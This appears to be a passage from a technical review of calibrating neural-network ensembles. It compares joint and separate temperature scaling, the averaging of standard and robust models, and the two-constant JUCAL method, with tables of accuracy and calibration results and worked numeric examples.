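Joint scaling was as good as or better than separate scaling on every task, but it was better than not scaling at all on only two of the four, and only slightly. On NCI1 it made ECE worse, though the test set has only 822 graphs, so sampling noise probably accounts for much of each ECE value. NLL on NCI1 was almost the same with all three methods.

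In a single-run comparison, joint scaling and scaling last had nearly identical ECE and NLL. So the important choice may be whether developers fit the temperature to the members' own losses or to the ensemble's loss. Whether they apply it before or after averaging seems to matter less on in-distribution data.

Joint scaling needs examples that none of the members trained on, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt found that the size of this calibration set matters. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, average NLL was 0.544 with joint scaling, compared with 0.129 without scaling, and the result varied greatly between runs. Some sets of 50 images probably contained no mistakes, or almost none, which drives the temperature towards zero. Holding out 20% of the data made the temperature stable but left less data for training, and the ensemble's error rose from about 4.1% to 4.7%. Holding out between 1% and 5% usually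 worked best.

A compromise is to have neighbouring members share half of their held-out data. Every example can then be used to train some members, but only pairs of members can be tested together. On AG News with 5% held out, fitting a joint temperature to these pairs gave an ECE of 2.8%, compared with 2.1% when all eight members shared one calibration set. This fits the argument about ensemble size, since a temperature that suits two members may be too high for eight.

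Developers can also stop training when the ensemble's loss stops improving, which means its members train for longer than they would alone. In these experiments the members usually became worse calibrated, but the ensemble became more accurate and its calibration improved on three of the four tasks. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit.

### Averaging a standard and a robust model

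Kumar and colleagues scale first for another reason, to balance the very different standard and robust models described earlier. For Living17 and Entity30, the robust model was a pretrained network with only its last layer trained on the task. For Waterbirds, it was a network trained with GroupDRO.

The method has two steps and uses no shifted data:

1. On in-distribution validation data, find the temperature for each model that makes its average confidence equal to its accuracy.
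2. Average the two models' scaled probabilities.

The theory behind the method assumes that the two models' outputs, $s$ and $r$, are independent among examples of the same class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid s, r) \;\propto\; \frac{P(y \mid s)\,P(y \mid r)}{P(y)}.$$

If the classes are equally common and both models are calibrated, the best way to combine them is to multiply their probabilities, just as the earlier two-cue classifier multiplied the odds from the background and the shape. Calibration matters because a model with greatly inflated logits would dominate the product. But in their experiments, Kumar and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, because averaging was slightly more reliable on shifted data.

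They tested 11 natural shifts, such as new subclasses, new countries and new styles of picture, and three shifts with anticorrelated cues. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Test data | Standard model | Robust model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution data for the natural shifts | 88.7 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| 11 natural shifts | 65.2 | 72.3 | 74.5 |
| Living17, new subclasses | 77.7 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
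| Entity30, new subclasses | 60.7 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| Worst group, three shifts with anticorrelated cues | 61 | 83 | about 75 |

The ensemble's figure in the last row is calculated from its published averages over 11 and 14 shifts. The three tests in that row were Waterbirds, sentence pairs with misleading negations, and online comments in which mentions of a religious identity were misleading. On these tests, the ensemble's result fell between those of its two members, as the theory predicts. Including a model that follows a misleading cue hurts the ensemble when the cue points to the wrong class. The theory also assumes that class frequencies stay the same. If they change substantially, the ensemble may do worse than the robust model even without such cues.

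Over all 14 shifts, calibrating the models before averaging raised accuracy on shifted data from 73.1% to 74.7%. Weighting the models to maximise in-distribution accuracy gave only 72.1%, presumably because it favours the standard model. On a subset of the datasets, an ensemble of two robust models reached 76.2% under shift, close to the mixed pair's 76.5%. The mixed pair had a larger advantage on in-distribution data from the same subset, with 91.8% compared with 89.7%.

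These results concern accuracy and don't show that the ensemble's confidence was reliable. Even after calibration, its members had an ECE on shifted data of 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones. On satellite data from Africa, for which the models had no training labels, the robust model was 5 points more accurate than the standard model but 6 points less confident.

The gap equation gives a rough limit on the ensemble's overconfidence. A model's average gap can't exceed its ECE, so the two members were overconfident by at most 9 points on average. If the ECE figures cover the 11 natural shifts, the ensemble's average gap was at most about +3 points, because it was nearly 6 points more accurate than its average member and averaging can't have raised confidence above the members' average. Its ECE could still have been much higher, because overconfidence on some inputs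 can cancel underconfidence on others in the average gap.

Averaging calibrated models can produce poorly calibrated predictions, as the two-cue example shows. Suppose one model uses only the background and has confidence 0.95, while the other uses only the shape and has confidence 0.80. Both are calibrated on the training data. Their average always predicts the class the background indicates, with confidence 0.875 when the cues agree and 0.575 when they don't. On data like the training data, it is right 95% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.81, so it is 14 points underconfident. If the background becomes uninformative, it is right half of the time with a mean confidence of 0.725, so it is 22.5 points overconfident. The earlier classifier, which multiplies the odds, is 41 points overconfident in that case.

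### Scaling confidence and disagreement separately

An ensemble can be uncertain because each member is uncertain or because confident members disagree. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that a single temperature can't increase one kind of uncertainty while reducing the other. Their method uses two constants. If $\bar z(x)$ is the average of the members' logits, the prediction is

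$$p(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar z(x) + c_2\,\bigl[z_m(x) - \bar z(x)\bigr]}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ acts as a temperature shared by all members, and $c_2$ stretches or shrinks the differences between them. Setting $c_2 = 1$ gives joint temperature scaling, while setting $c_2 = 0$ makes all members give the same prediction, based on the average logits.

To find the constants, the algorithm tries many pairs of values. For each pair, it applies the formula to every calibration example and computes the ensemble's NLL. It keeps the pair with the lowest NLL. The search requires only the members' outputs and takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor, even for ensembles of language models.

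In a two-class task, two inputs can have the same average probability of class A even if the ensemble members agree on only one of them. For example, the average is 0.863 both when all three members give 0.863 and when they give 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70. Scaling last always gives both inputs the same confidence. With $c_1 = 0.8$ and $c_2 = 2$, confidence instead rises to 0.91 on the input where the members agree and falls to 0.72 on the other.

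Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text classification tasks, using either all or a tenth of the training data. They built ensembles of 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models by repeatedly adding the model that most reduced the validation loss. Compared with other calibration methods, JUCAL reduced NLL by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% at the same coverage. On most datasets and measures, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with temperature scaling applied after their predictions were combined, and used about a tenth of the compute per prediction.

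In the experiments, JUCAL and scaling first both improved how well the ensemble ranked examples by uncertainty, while scaling last had no effect on the ranking. The paper's main measures don't include ECE, so it isn't clear how much of JUCAL's improvement in NLL comes from calibration and how much from better separation of easy and difficult examples.

The JUCAL paper is a preliminary version, and its text classification tests split the validation and test data at random, so they don't test a change in population. Toy examples show that JUCAL can lower confidence far from the training data, but only if the ensemble members disagree more there. If all members rely on the same background and produce the same logits, $z_m - \bar z$ is zero and $c_2$ has no effect. JUCAL then reduces to ordinary temperature scaling, and a landbird over water gets the same confidence as a waterbird that produces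 the same logits.

### Evidence from subgroups and noisy labels

Of the results above, only those of Kumar and colleagues on the three anticorrelated shifts compare subgroups directly, and they measure worst-group accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration on the unseen subclasses of Living17 and Entity30, but they pooled the subclasses, so their finding that scaling first is better under shift applies to the average across them. Some subclasses could still be much worse calibrated than others.

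None of these results comes from an experiment that added wrong labels. Heiss and colleagues use "label noise" to mean the uncertainty that remains because the inputs don't determine the class.

The likely effect of wrong calibration labels has to be inferred from Penso's findings on single networks and the confidence inequality. Suppose a two-class ensemble is right 92% of the time, its members are right 90% of the time, and averaging lowers confidence by 3 points. If 10% of the calibration labels are flipped at random, measured accuracy falls to 83.6% for the ensemble and 82% for its members. Scaling after averaging then gives a mean confidence of about 0.84, which is 8 points too low. Scaling before averaging sets the members' confidence to about 0.82, and averaging then adds its own underconfidence to that caused by the wrong labels. If averaging again lowers confidence by 3 points, the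 ensemble's confidence is 0.79, or 13 points too low.
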